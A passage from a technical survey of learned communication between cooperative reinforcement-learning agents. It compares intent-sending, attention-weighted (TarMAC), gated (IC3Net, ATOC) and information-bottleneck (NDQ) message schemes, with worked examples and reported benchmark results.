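# Learned communication between reinforcement-learning agents: sending future intents versus sparse message passing

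## What agents can tell each other, and why observations may not be enough

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several decision-making programs, or agents, learn to act in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In cooperative problems, all agents receive the same reward, so a group of warehouse robots, for example, would be rewarded as a team. Each agent usually sees only its own surroundings, so researchers often give the agents a channel for messages, and the agents learn what the messages mean during training.

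Most systems send a summary of what the sender has seen. A smaller group sends an intent, which is a message about what the sender will do over one or more future steps. Kim, Park and Sung (2021) introduce their system in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with the everyday example of a car's turn signal, which shows where the car is about to go but nothing of the driver's view of the road. Whether an intent is worth sending depends on what the recipient could have worked out without it, and determining that requires a formal model of the team's task.

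### A team with partial views

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with a set of agents, a set of world states $s$, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent. A transition function gives the probability that the agents' joint action moves the world from one state to another, and an observation function gives the probability of what each agent then sees. A reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the whole team a shared reward for taking joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less.

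No agent sees $s$. Agent $i$ has only its local history $h_i$, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far, which its policy $\pi_i$ maps to an action or to probabilities over actions. Solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward. Amato counts about $10^{23{,}517{,}968}$ possible sets of policies for four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, and histories of ten steps.

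Agents have different histories, so they hold different beliefs about the hidden state. *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the value of communication to this difference, because agents can resolve each other's uncertainty. Formally, a message is one more action that other agents observe. When the message arrives matters a good deal. In the model of Kim and colleagues, a message sent at step $t$ reaches the others at step $t+1$, after they have acted at step $t$, but much of the theory assumes that messages arrive immediately, before anyone acts.

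### How the agents learn

Many of the systems use action values, or Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following a given policy. When the state is hidden, the history replaces $s$. An agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, though in training it sometimes picks at random to try alternatives. This is harder when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment includes the others. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) explains that their changing behaviour makes the environment non-stationary, so a value that was right early in training may be wrong later.

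The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. While the team trains in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use every agent's observations and the true state. After training, each agent acts only on its own history and any messages it receives. In the classical version, agents receive no messages (*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, 2026).

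QMIX, by Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, is the best-known method of this type that works with Q-values. Each agent has a network that computes its own value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, and a mixing network combines these into a value for the team, $Q_{tot}$, under the constraint

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's. So if every agent picks its own best action, the result is the best joint action according to $Q_{tot}$, and the agents don't need the mixing network after training. But QMIX cannot fully represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same step, which is the kind of task where sharing intents would be useful.

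Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on small StarCraft II battles in which each agent controls one unit. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of such battles that researchers use to compare team-learning methods by win rate.

### Messages that training shapes

Two systems from 2016 became models for later work on learned messages. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first treated a message as an action with its own Q-value. This is hard to learn because a useful message earns reward only if the recipient already interprets it correctly, which rarely happens early in training. Their alternative, Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), connects the sender's output directly to the recipient's network during training, when the message is a real number with some noise added. If the recipient's value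 estimate is wrong, the gradient of the error flows back through the channel into the sender's network and shows which way to change the message. After training, the agent sends only a 0 or a 1, depending on the sign of that number.

CommNet, introduced in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016), uses the same backward flow but sends continuous vectors. Each agent receives the average of the other agents' hidden states (the internal vectors of their networks) and updates its own, and the exchange can repeat several times before the agents act. In one test, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull one of five levers, seeing only their own identity numbers. The team's score was the share of levers pulled by at least one agent. Trained with reinforcement learning, CommNet scored 0.94, and the same network without messages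 scored 0.59. That baseline is weak, since five agents choosing uniformly at random would score about 0.67. CommNet's gain over random choice is smaller than its gain over the baseline, but still large.

A plain average gives every sender the same weight. Attention replaces it with a weighted average. Each item $j$ carries a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$, a query vector $q$ expresses what is relevant at the moment, and the output is

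$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q^{\top}k_1}{\sqrt{d}}, \frac{q^{\top}k_2}{\sqrt{d}}, \dots\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and the softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one. The items can be messages from different senders, or the successive steps of a single agent's plan.

### Content and traffic

Suppose a robot finds a corridor blocked. It can tell a teammate that the corridor is blocked. This is an observation message, computed from what the sender has seen so far, raw or compressed. It can tell the teammate to take the stairs, which is a recommendation about what the recipient should do. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) gives a similar example of direct communication between robots: "Bring tool T to location (x,y)". Or the robot can announce that it will take the stairs itself,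 which is an intent. An observation leaves the recipient to work out the consequences. A good recommendation requires the sender to know something about the recipient's situation, and an intent is useful only to the extent that the sender later acts on it.

Messages about observations are the most common. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) lists 28 systems under existing knowledge and four under "imagined future knowledge", which includes intended actions, action probabilities and longer plans. The distinction is less clear than these counts suggest, because a learned message is an unlabelled vector and designers who encode plans usually encode observations too. The classification describes what goes into the message network, which may differ from what a recipient gets out of the vector.

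How often to send messages, and to whom, is a separate choice from what to send. In CommNet's traffic task, most message vectors were close to zero, although nothing in the set-up rewarded silence. Sparse communication schemes deliberately withhold messages, or parts of them, that are not expected to help. Amato describes one such design, Variance Based Control, in which an agent asks for information only when its own two best actions are close in value, and teammates reply only if their message would change that comparison. In targeted communication, each recipient gives different weights to different senders' messages. Any of these schemes could carry observations or intents. So when an experiment compares an intent-sending system with a sparse or targeted one that sends observations, the systems differ in both message content and message traffic, and a difference in score does not by itself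 show which mattered. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared 29 publications and found no scheme that was best for every problem.

### The argument that intents are redundant

If every agent can send everything it sees without penalty, and the messages arrive intact before anyone has to act, a team can do no better than to share all its observations. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) proved this in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002.

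The proof shows that agents who share every observation can imitate any other way of using the channel, including silence, lies and announcements of plans. Suppose another scheme earns the team an expected reward of $K$. If the agents share every observation instead, each can reconstruct, step by step from the beginning, which messages its teammates would have sent under that scheme and what everyone would have believed on receiving them. Each agent can then act as it would have under that scheme, so the team's expected reward is again $K$. Full sharing therefore does at least as well as any other scheme, and may do better with a better rule for acting on the shared observations. It also makes planning easier in the worst case, because the team now faces the problem of a single agent with one large joint action. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs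 with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) states the same reduction to a single-agent problem for agents that share all their actions and observations.

The same argument applies to intents. Suppose sender $j$ follows a deterministic policy $\pi_j$, and the recipient knows that policy and the sender's whole history $h_j$, including the messages $j$ has received. The recipient can then compute the sender's next action, $\pi_j(h_j)$. Given the history, the intent therefore has no mutual information with the action, meaning that learning the intent does not reduce the recipient's uncertainty about the action. A plan for several steps also adds no information if the recipient has the same model of the world as the sender. The sender's later actions depend on future observations, which the sender has to forecast, and the recipient can make the same forecast from the same history.

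The premise is plausible because many systems train one network for all agents, so the recipient already has a copy of the sender's policy.

### Where the argument gives way

In practice, an intent can still help by giving the recipient information that it could not have computed itself or would otherwise have had to compute.

Policies that are still changing belong to the former case. During training, a recipient has learned to respond to how its teammate behaved some time ago, so the teammate's current policy is new information. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) counts other agents' policies as a source of uncertainty alongside the hidden state. NeurComm, one of the systems in the survey by Zhu and colleagues, sends the sender's action probabilities to its neighbours partly for this reason. This advantage disappears once training stops and the policies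 are fixed, so an intent that helps only for this reason is useful only during training.

If the sender chooses its action at random, the recipient cannot work out the choice even from the sender's full history. When $\pi_j$ assigns equal probability to four actions, the recipient can learn only those probabilities from the history, and no amount of computation will recover the two bits needed to identify the action drawn. Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy without randomness, so a perfectly trained team would never need to choose at random. But policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, train random policies, and agents that learn from Q-values act at random part of the time to explore.

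When bandwidth is limited, an agent can send fewer bits by sharing its intended action instead of its observations. With Amato's figures of five possible observations and four actions, a ten-step history of observations takes about 23 bits and the next action takes two. The saving is smaller if the recipient already has the earlier observations, since it then needs only the latest one, which takes 2.3 bits. The gap becomes serious when an observation is a camera image, or when the recipient was out of range for the first nine steps. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) lists both bandwidth and outdated information among the main obstacles to communication between agents.

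Delay makes a shared observation stale, because at step $t+1$ the recipient has the sender's history only up to $t$, while the sender is acting on a newer observation. Kim and colleagues tested a message containing the sender's current observation and action. It did about as well as no message at all in their three environments, which they attributed to the one-step lag. The lag may not be the whole explanation, because each agent could already see where the others were in all three environments, so an observation message would have added little even if it had arrived on time. Delay also doesn't refute the redundancy argument, because a recipient with enough computing power could still forecast from the stale history whatever the sender could forecast from it.

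However, in a team of $n$ agents, each would need enough computing power to run $n-1$ other policies at every step, each on its own history, and to reconstruct any messages those policies depend on. Forecasting several steps ahead also requires a model of the world. When an agent sends its intent, it does this computation once for all its teammates.

### Two agents, two goals

For example, two identical agents might be in a room with two goals, A and B. Both agents see everything in the room, including each other. They choose at the same time, and the team scores 1 if they choose different goals and 0 otherwise. Sharing observations cannot help because each agent already sees everything the other sees.

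If each agent runs the same policy and picks A with probability $\alpha$, they succeed with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. This is never more than one half, and it reaches one half only when each agent in effect tosses a fair coin. Identical agents that do not randomise always collide. Now let one agent toss its coin early and send the result, a single bit, before the other chooses. The other takes the remaining goal, and the team succeeds every time. (Only one of them may announce; if both do so at once, the announcements can collide just as the choices did.)

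*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a game with this structure, the XOR game. It proves that agents sharing one policy cannot score above one half, while agents with separate policies can learn to score 1 without exchanging anything, because one can learn always to go to A and the other always to B. It also proves that QMIX and related methods cannot represent the game's payoffs. Agents trained with these methods can still make the right choices if training happens to tip one agent's values towards A and the other's towards B, even though those values don't describe the game correctly.

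Foerster and colleagues wrote that agents have an incentive to communicate only under partial observability. In the example, this claim holds if a fixed convention is available. Without one, a single bit raises the team's chance of success from one half to certainty, even though nothing in the room is hidden. The claim could be defended by treating the coin toss as a private observation, but reporting the toss is then equivalent to sending an intent.

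Agents can follow a convention without sending messages, and they can base it on anything they all see. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* describes robots that meet at one place when the sun shines and at another when it does not. But the agents must all follow the same convention. Fu and colleagues observe that which of the two solutions training reaches depends on the initial policies. If each training run is equally likely to reach either solution, and agents from different runs are paired, half of the pairs will head for the same goal every time. In the lever game, no fixed assignment of 500 agents to five levers works for every group of five. What does work is a rule that ranks the group's agents by identity number and has each pull the lever matching its rank. To follow this rule, each agent needs to know who else is playing, and an observation message is enough to convey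 that.

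## TarMAC: messages weighted by relevance to the recipient

CommNet averages its messages, so a car nearing a junction gives a report from the far side of town the same weight as one from the car about to cross its path. TarMAC (Targeted Multi-Agent Communication) replaces the average with attention, which weights each message by its relevance to the recipient. Its messages convey observations, and it served as a point of comparison for CoDe, a later system that sends intents over delayed channels.

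### From signature to action

*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) gives each agent a recurrent network whose hidden state $h_i^t$ summarises what agent $i$ has seen and received up to step $t$. At every step the network produces action probabilities and a two-part message. The signature $k_i$ (16 numbers) encodes what kind of recipient the message is meant for, and the value $v_i$ (32 numbers) carries the content. Every teammate receives both parts.

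At the next step, recipient $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its own hidden state and matches it against the signatures:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\left(q_j^{\top}k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(q_j^{\top}k_l/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\,v_i,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a signature. The weighted sum $c_j$ enters the recipient's network together with its new observation, and the agent acts. The sum includes the recipient's own message, so an agent that has already reached its goal can put most of the weight on itself and stay where it is.

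In this example, a recipient with the query $(2, 0, 1, 0)$ receives messages from three senders, and we leave out its own message. Each signature has four numbers to keep the arithmetic short, since $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Each value is a position on a map.

| Sender | Signature | Match, divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 4) |
| 2 | (0, 3, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | (2, 8) |
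| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | (6, 0) |

The exponentials of 2, 0 and 1 are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives the weights. The recipient gets $(8.3, 3.4)$, which is closer to sender 1's position than the plain average $(6, 4)$ but doesn't match any agent's actual position. Training can concentrate the weights more by making queries or signatures larger. With a query four times as large, the weights become 0.98, 0.0003 and 0.02, and the weighted sum is $(9.9, 3.9)$.

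TarMAC can also run a second round of messages before anyone acts. Each agent first merges what it received into its hidden state,

$$h_j' = \tanh\left(W\,[c_j \,\|\, h_j]\right),$$

where $\|$ joins two vectors end to end and $W$ is a learned matrix. It then computes a new signature, value and query from $h_j'$, and the exchange repeats. An agent can therefore pass on something it has only just heard.

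### What the message contains

The sender computes the whole message from $h_i^t$, so the content depends only on the sender's history. The networks learn from the task reward alone. As in DIAL, gradients flow back from the recipient into the sender's network. In TarMAC they are guided by a critic, a second network that estimates Q-values from all agents' hidden states and actions during training. The training objective has no term for predicting the sender's next action, and Zhu and colleagues list TarMAC among the systems that send existing knowledge.

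A message could still carry some information about the sender's intent, because the sender computes both the message and its action probabilities from the same hidden state. The one-step delay makes this harder, because the sender would have to predict its next observation to communicate the action it will take when the message arrives. It would learn to do this only if the reward happened to favor it.

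### The experiments

Das and colleagues tested TarMAC on three cooperative tasks. In SHAPES, four agents move over an image of coloured shapes. Each agent sees a 5×5 patch, knows its own coordinates and must reach a shape of a given colour. The reward at each step is the share of agents on their goals. In the hard version of the traffic junction, up to 20 cars drive fixed routes through four connected junctions. Each car sees a 3×3 area and chooses only between gas and brake. In House3D, a set of simulated homes, four agents with first-person vision have 500 steps to gather within half a metre of a fireplace. The table gives success rates in per cent.

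| Task | No messages | Averaged messages | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30×30, all seek red | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| SHAPES, 50×50, all seek red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| SHAPES, 50×50, goals red, red, green and blue | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Hard traffic junction | 74.1 | 78.9 (CommNet) | 84.6 (one round), 97.1 (two rounds) |
| House3D | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |

When all agents seek red, attention adds almost nothing to averaging. A plausible reason is that an agent with nothing to report can send a vector near zero, which leaves mostly useful reports in the average. This stops working when the goals differ, because a sighting of blue is then useful to one agent and noise to the rest. With mixed goals, TarMAC scored 3.4 points higher than averaging, but the two scores have standard errors of 2.5 and 2.1 points over five training runs, so the gain could easily be chance. Sending messages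 of any kind added much more, about 13 points. In House3D, attention raised success by 4.6 points and cut the average journey from 101 steps to 83, compared with 187 for agents without messages.

In one SHAPES episode, an agent looking for blue shifted its attention weight to messages from a teammate that was passing over blue, and later reached the blue area itself. Das and colleagues infer that the message's signature probably encoded the colour and its value the coordinates. The episode is consistent with this interpretation but cannot establish it alone.

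On the hard junction, attention scored 5.7 points higher than CommNet, and a second round of messages added another 12.5. A third round brought no further improvement. There are no matching scores for averaged messages with one round and with two, so it is unclear how much of the 97.1% comes from targeting and how much from the second round.

TarMAC's most quoted result on message size comes from the same task. Cutting the value from 64 numbers to one hardly changed the success rate, and a second round of communication helped far more than longer messages did. TarMAC explains that the range of one real number can be divided into enough intervals to cover everything a car needs to convey. But the experiment varied only the length of the value. If the signature kept its usual 16 numbers, the whole message shrank only from 80 numbers to 17.

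The result also does not carry over to every task. In *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) retrained TarMAC with message budgets ranging from 64 numbers per agent per step down to one, counting extra rounds against the budget. As the budget shrank, TarMAC's scores fell in predator-prey (a grid search for a stationary prey) and in the traffic junction, and held fairly steady only in a navigation task. Even with the full budget, TarMAC succeeded in 71% of medium traffic episodes, compared with 77% for CommNet and 97% for SLIM, their own system. The cars in these tests could see nothing around them, so the task depends more on messages than it did in the original experiments. SLIM also delivers messages within the same step. Canesse and colleagues consider TarMAC's one-step lag a weakness, which extra rounds can reduce only by using more bandwidth.

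Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of a second communication round at a five-car junction. It lowered TarMAC's success per message by about 38%. Two rounds double the number of messages, so success per message would have fallen by 50% if success had stayed the same. The second round therefore did raise success, but not in proportion to the added messages. With one round, TarMAC learned fastest of five systems but ended with the lowest success per message.

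### Targeted, but not sparse

TarMAC does not reduce the number of messages sent, although Wittner classes it as selective communication and Das and colleagues describe agents as selecting whom to address. Every agent broadcasts its whole message to every other agent at every step, which is why Zhu and colleagues class it as full communication. With 20 cars on the road, that makes 380 deliveries per round, regardless of how many are relevant to the recipient.

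The weights never reach zero either, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. Sender 2 in the example kept a weight of 0.0003 even under the sharper query. *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (2019) objects that softmax usually gives some weight to unrelated agents at the expense of those that matter. *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems* (2020) replaces softmax with a function that can output exact zeros, and treats each zero as a missing link between two agents. An exact zero would save little in TarMAC, because the recipient computes the weight from a signature that has already arrived, and saving the whole transmission requires the sender to decide beforehand whether to send.

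### Gates that decide when to send

IC3Net makes that decision with a gate. In the design of Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, a small network $f^g$ reads the sender's hidden state and outputs 0 or 1, and recipient $j$ among $J$ agents gets

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{i \ne j} g_i\,h_i, \qquad g_i \in \{0, 1\},$$

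where $C$ is a learned matrix. A choice between 0 and 1 has no slope for a gradient to follow, so the gate learns by REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely when high reward follows it. Each agent also has its own reward instead of a shared one.

In a competitive version of predator-prey, where predators that reach the prey split the reward, the predators learned to send messages while searching and to stop once they had arrived. When predators earned more for arriving together, their gates stayed open almost all the time. Singh and colleagues advise fixing the gate at 1 in cooperative tasks, so that agents always send, and did so in the traffic junction. Canesse and colleagues also found that IC3Net's gate stayed open in their cooperative tests. In a Dec-POMDP, then, such a gate is likely to prevent very few messages unless the reward penalizes sending.

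Das and colleagues combined the two systems by keeping IC3Net's gate and replacing its message averaging with TarMAC's attention, so that senders choose when to speak and recipients weight what arrives. In predator-prey with ten individually rewarded predators on a 20×20 grid, the average search fell from 52.4 steps to 41.7, and to 35.6 with two rounds of communication. With five predators on a 10×10 grid, the gain was only a quarter of a step. These step counts don't show how many messages the gate withheld.

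The IC3Net figure has also been hard to reproduce. In *When to Communicate*, IC3Net took 75.3 steps on the 20×20 grid, close to the limit of 80, with training settings meant to match the original. *When to Communicate* replaces the learned gate with a rule that an agent sends a message only if its belief, a vector of eight probabilities, differs from the recipient's by more than a threshold. The best threshold raised success on the 20×20 grid from 31% to 42%, but on the 10×10 grid IC3Net did better than the rule at every threshold. The rule also requires the other agent's previous belief, which would have to be transmitted.

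*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) introduces ATOC, which uses attention as a gate on communication. Every 15 steps, a classifier decides whether an agent should form a group with a limited number of nearby agents. Training compares the group's average Q-value when its agents act on each other's messages and when they act alone. The larger the gain from messages, the more likely the classifier becomes to open communication. With 50 agents and 50 landmarks to occupy, ATOC occupied 92% of the landmarks and CommNet 12%. Switching off ATOC's messages after training lowered that share to 40%.

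Jiang and Lu describe ATOC's messages as encoding both observation and "action intention", so Zhu and colleagues count them as imagined future knowledge. The message is a hidden layer partway between observation and action, and the agent chooses its action only after merging in the group's messages. The training includes no check that the layer predicts this action. If any hidden layer between observation and action counted as an intent, TarMAC's messages would nearly qualify too.

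A gate can even increase traffic. In *Learning Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth by Message Pruning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) counted the messages sent by a version of ATOC adapted to their own tasks. It sent 37% as many messages as full communication with four cars, 64% with eight and 113% with sixteen, and 393% in a task of setting the power of wifi access points. The figure can exceed 100% because one agent can belong to several groups and send messages in each. Their own system, Gated-ACML, opens its gate only when the expected gain in Q-value exceeds a threshold. In the car tasks, it sent between 24% and 30% of full traffic and earned more reward than the same system without a gate. In the wifi and packet-routing tasks, it also sent fewer messages but earned less reward.

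### Putting a price on messages

*Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) added gates to TarMAC and subtracted a small penalty from the training objective for every message sent. In predator-prey with ten agents, ordinary TarMAC succeeded in 81% of episodes with 711 messages per agent, which equals one message to each of nine teammates at each of 79 steps. The gated version succeeded in 83% with 182 messages per agent, about three quarters fewer, with no measurable loss in performance. A penalty ten times as large cut the count to seven messages, and success fell to 21%.

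They also tested whether the gate would close without a penalty, using a game in which one of five agents knows a secret and can share it with a single broadcast. The other four have nothing to report. With a gate but no penalty, all five TarMAC agents still sent over 60 of a possible 76 messages each. Adding the penalty reduced this to 17 for the agent with the secret and almost none for the others, but the others' average score fell to 12.6 out of 20, compared with 18.4 without gates.

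Vijay and colleagues suspect that softmax interferes with gating. Their formula gives a withheld message a matching score of zero, and since $e^0 = 1$, a silent sender still receives a share of the weight. If senders 2 and 3 in the earlier example fell silent, sender 1's weight would rise only to 0.79, and the rest would go to empty messages. A variant that scores each message separately did much better in the secret game, where the agent that knew the secret sent about six messages and the others scored 17.1 on average. In predator-prey, however, the variant did worse than ordinary TarMAC both without gates (66% success against 81%) and with gates under a small penalty, so softmax can't be the whole problem. Under heavier penalties it did no worse, but both versions succeeded in fewer than 40% of episodes.

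Early in training, messages carry no meaning but are still penalized, so agents may stop sending before they have learned to communicate anything useful. Vijay and colleagues therefore ran half of the training episodes without the penalty. They also trained a separate gate for each pair of agents, which makes communication both targeted and sparse. In a game with three secrets and three intended recipients, the agents that held secrets learned to send only to their own partners. NDQ is more fine-grained and withholds parts of a message instead of the whole.

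## NDQ and MAIC: short messages that shape the recipient's choice

In QMIX, each agent's value function depends only on the agent's own history. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced NDQ, short for nearly decomposable Q-functions. NDQ keeps QMIX's mixing network but adds incoming messages to the inputs of each agent's value function, which becomes $Q_j(h_j, a_j, m_j^{in})$. Agents are meant to act on their own most of the time and to send a few numbers when a teammate's choice depends on them.

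### What NDQ's training rewards

Agent $i$ computes a separate message for each teammate $j$. A network takes $h_i$ and the recipient's identity and outputs a short list of means $\mu_{ij}$. The message $m_{ij}$ is this list plus noise with variance 1 in each component. Wang and colleagues call a component a "bit", but it is a real number. The recipient uses the message within the same step, so NDQ doesn't have TarMAC's lag.

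Besides the usual error in the team's Q-value, training includes an objective for the messages themselves. For sender $i$ it is to maximise

$$J = \sum_{j}\Big[\, I\big(A_j; M_{ij} \mid h_j, M_{(-i)j}\big) - \beta\,\mathcal{H}(M_{ij}) \Big],$$

where $A_j$ is the recipient's action and $M_{(-i)j}$ stands for the messages $j$ gets from everyone else. The first term is the mutual information between the message and the recipient's action, given everything else the recipient knows, so a message that only repeats another sender's information earns nothing. The second term penalises the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of the messages, which is a measure of how widely they vary. Without this penalty the network could assign every history its own region of the message space, and no message would stand out as unnecessary.

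Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so Wang and colleagues replace each with a bound. Mutual information is the uncertainty before the message minus the uncertainty after it:

$$I = \mathcal{H}\big(A_j \mid h_j, M_{(-i)j}\big) - \mathcal{H}\big(A_j \mid h_j, M_j^{in}\big).$$

The uncertainty before the message is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the result smaller. Computing the uncertainty after it would require the true probability of each action given what the recipient knows, which means averaging over all the histories its teammates might have had. A small network $q_\xi$ estimates these probabilities instead. On average, estimates can't predict the action better than the true probabilities would, so the result is a lower bound:

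$$I \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\xi(A_j \mid h_j, M_j^{in})\big].$$

Suppose the recipient moves half the time and waits the other half. Without a message, the best estimate for either action is 0.5, which gives a loss of $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If the message lets $q_\xi$ assign probability 0.95 to the action the recipient takes, the loss falls to 0.05.

The value of this bound is uninformative, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and mutual information is never negative. The bound still works as a training target because the omitted term doesn't depend on what sender $i$ transmits. So if the recipient's behaviour stays fixed, every improvement in the prediction reflects a more informative message.

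The entropy penalty needs a fixed noise level, since the network could otherwise lower the entropy simply by shrinking the noise towards zero. With the variance fixed at 1, $\mathcal{H}(M_{ij} \mid h_i)$ is a constant. Minimising the entropy is then the same as minimising the mutual information between the message and the sender's history, which has an upper bound:

$$\mathcal{H}(M_{ij}) - \mathcal{H}(M_{ij} \mid h_i) = I(M_{ij}; h_i) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_{ij}, \mathbf{I})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, \mathbf{I})\big)\Big].$$

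$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The inequality holds for any fixed reference distribution, and Wang and colleagues chose a normal distribution centred on zero so that useless messages would cluster around zero. When all variances are 1, the divergence is half the sum of the squared means. A component with mean 0.3 adds 0.045 to the divergence, and one with mean 4 adds 8.

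The combined loss, which training minimises, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{TD} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q_\xi(A_j \mid h_j, M_j^{in}) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_k \mu_{ij,k}^2\Big],$$

summed over senders and recipients, where $\mathcal{L}_{TD}$ is the error in the team's Q-value and $\lambda$ weights the message terms. The weight $\beta$ decides whether a component is worth its cost. A component with mean 4 that lowered the prediction cost from 0.69 to 0.05 would pay for itself at any $\beta$ below 0.08. A mean of 0.3 would be far cheaper, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the recipient could hardly tell 0.3 from 0. Informative components therefore have to move well away from zero.

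This separation allows agents to cut messages after training. An agent drops each component whose mean is within a hand-set threshold of zero and sends a mask showing which ones are missing. The recipient fills each gap with a 0 because its network takes an input of fixed length. If an agent drops every component of a message, it has nothing to send to that teammate.

### Sensors, hallways and separate rooms

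The first of three small tests has three sensors in a chain. Sensors 1 and 2 can scan area 1, and sensors 2 and 3 can scan area 2. Area 1 always contains a target worth 20, and half of the time area 2 contains one worth 30. Two sensors must scan the same area at once to find a target, and each sensor's scan reduces the reward by 5. When the second target is present, sensors 2 and 3 should scan area 2 for a net reward of 20 while sensor 1 switches off. When it is absent, sensors 1 and 2 should scan area 1 for a net reward of 10.

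This policy earns 15 per step on average, but sensor 1 cannot see area 2. Without messages, its best option is to scan every time, which wastes 5 whenever the second target appears and lowers the average to 12.5. QMIX scored exactly 12.5, the most a team can earn without messages.

With $\beta = 10^{-3}$, NDQ's sensor 3 learned to send sensor 1 a single number showing whether the second target was present, and all other messages fell below the threshold. The team still performed optimally with 80% of messages cut, but only one of the task's six sender-recipient pairs matters, so about 83% of the messages were never needed. Every message component fell below the threshold with $\beta = 1$, while sensors 2 and 3 both sent sensor 1 the same information with $\beta = 10^{-5}$.

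In the hallway task, two agents must reach a goal $g$ in the same step. Agent A starts at random in one of the positions $a_1$ to $a_4$ in one corridor, and agent B in one of $b_1$ to $b_4$ in another. Both corridors lead to $g$, which is next to $a_1$ and $b_1$. Each agent sees only its own position and can move left, move right or stay. The team earns 10 if both agents arrive together. If one arrives first, the episode ends with no reward. Episodes also end after 14 steps.

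QMIX lost about half of the games, while NDQ won all of them, even with 80% of message components cut. In one episode, agent A started at $a_4$ and agent B at $b_3$. Both moved left without sending anything until B reached $b_1$. B then stayed there and kept sending the number 5.24 until A reported that it had reached $a_1$, and they stepped into the goal together. The penalty for a component with mean 5.24 is 13.7 before multiplication by $\beta$, but in this strategy an agent incurs it only while it stands next to the goal.

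But the agents can solve the hallway without messages if they share a convention about when to arrive. If both always aim to reach $g$ on step 4, an agent that starts at $a_3$ waits one step and then walks, and one that starts at $a_1$ waits three. Each agent can follow this rule using only its own history. So QMIX failed because training didn't find the convention, and NDQ's success shows that a message was easier to learn.

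That advantage disappeared in larger hallways. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling*, used three agents in corridors of 2, 6 and 10 positions. NDQ seems to have learned a valid policy in only a few training runs, and QMIX almost always failed. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation for Online and Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports low scores or failure for NDQ and TarMAC with corridors of 4, 6 and 10 positions, and in a version with two groups that must arrive at different times. Agents that sent each other their full observations succeeded. An observation here is only a position, so there was little to compress, and learning what to leave out made the task harder.

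In the third task, independent search, two agents look for landmarks in separate 5×5 rooms and have nothing useful to tell each other. NDQ scored 96.0 both with and without its messages. A combination of QMIX and TarMAC did the same, so the result confirms that NDQ doesn't need messages here but doesn't distinguish it from the other method.

### StarCraft and the 80% claim

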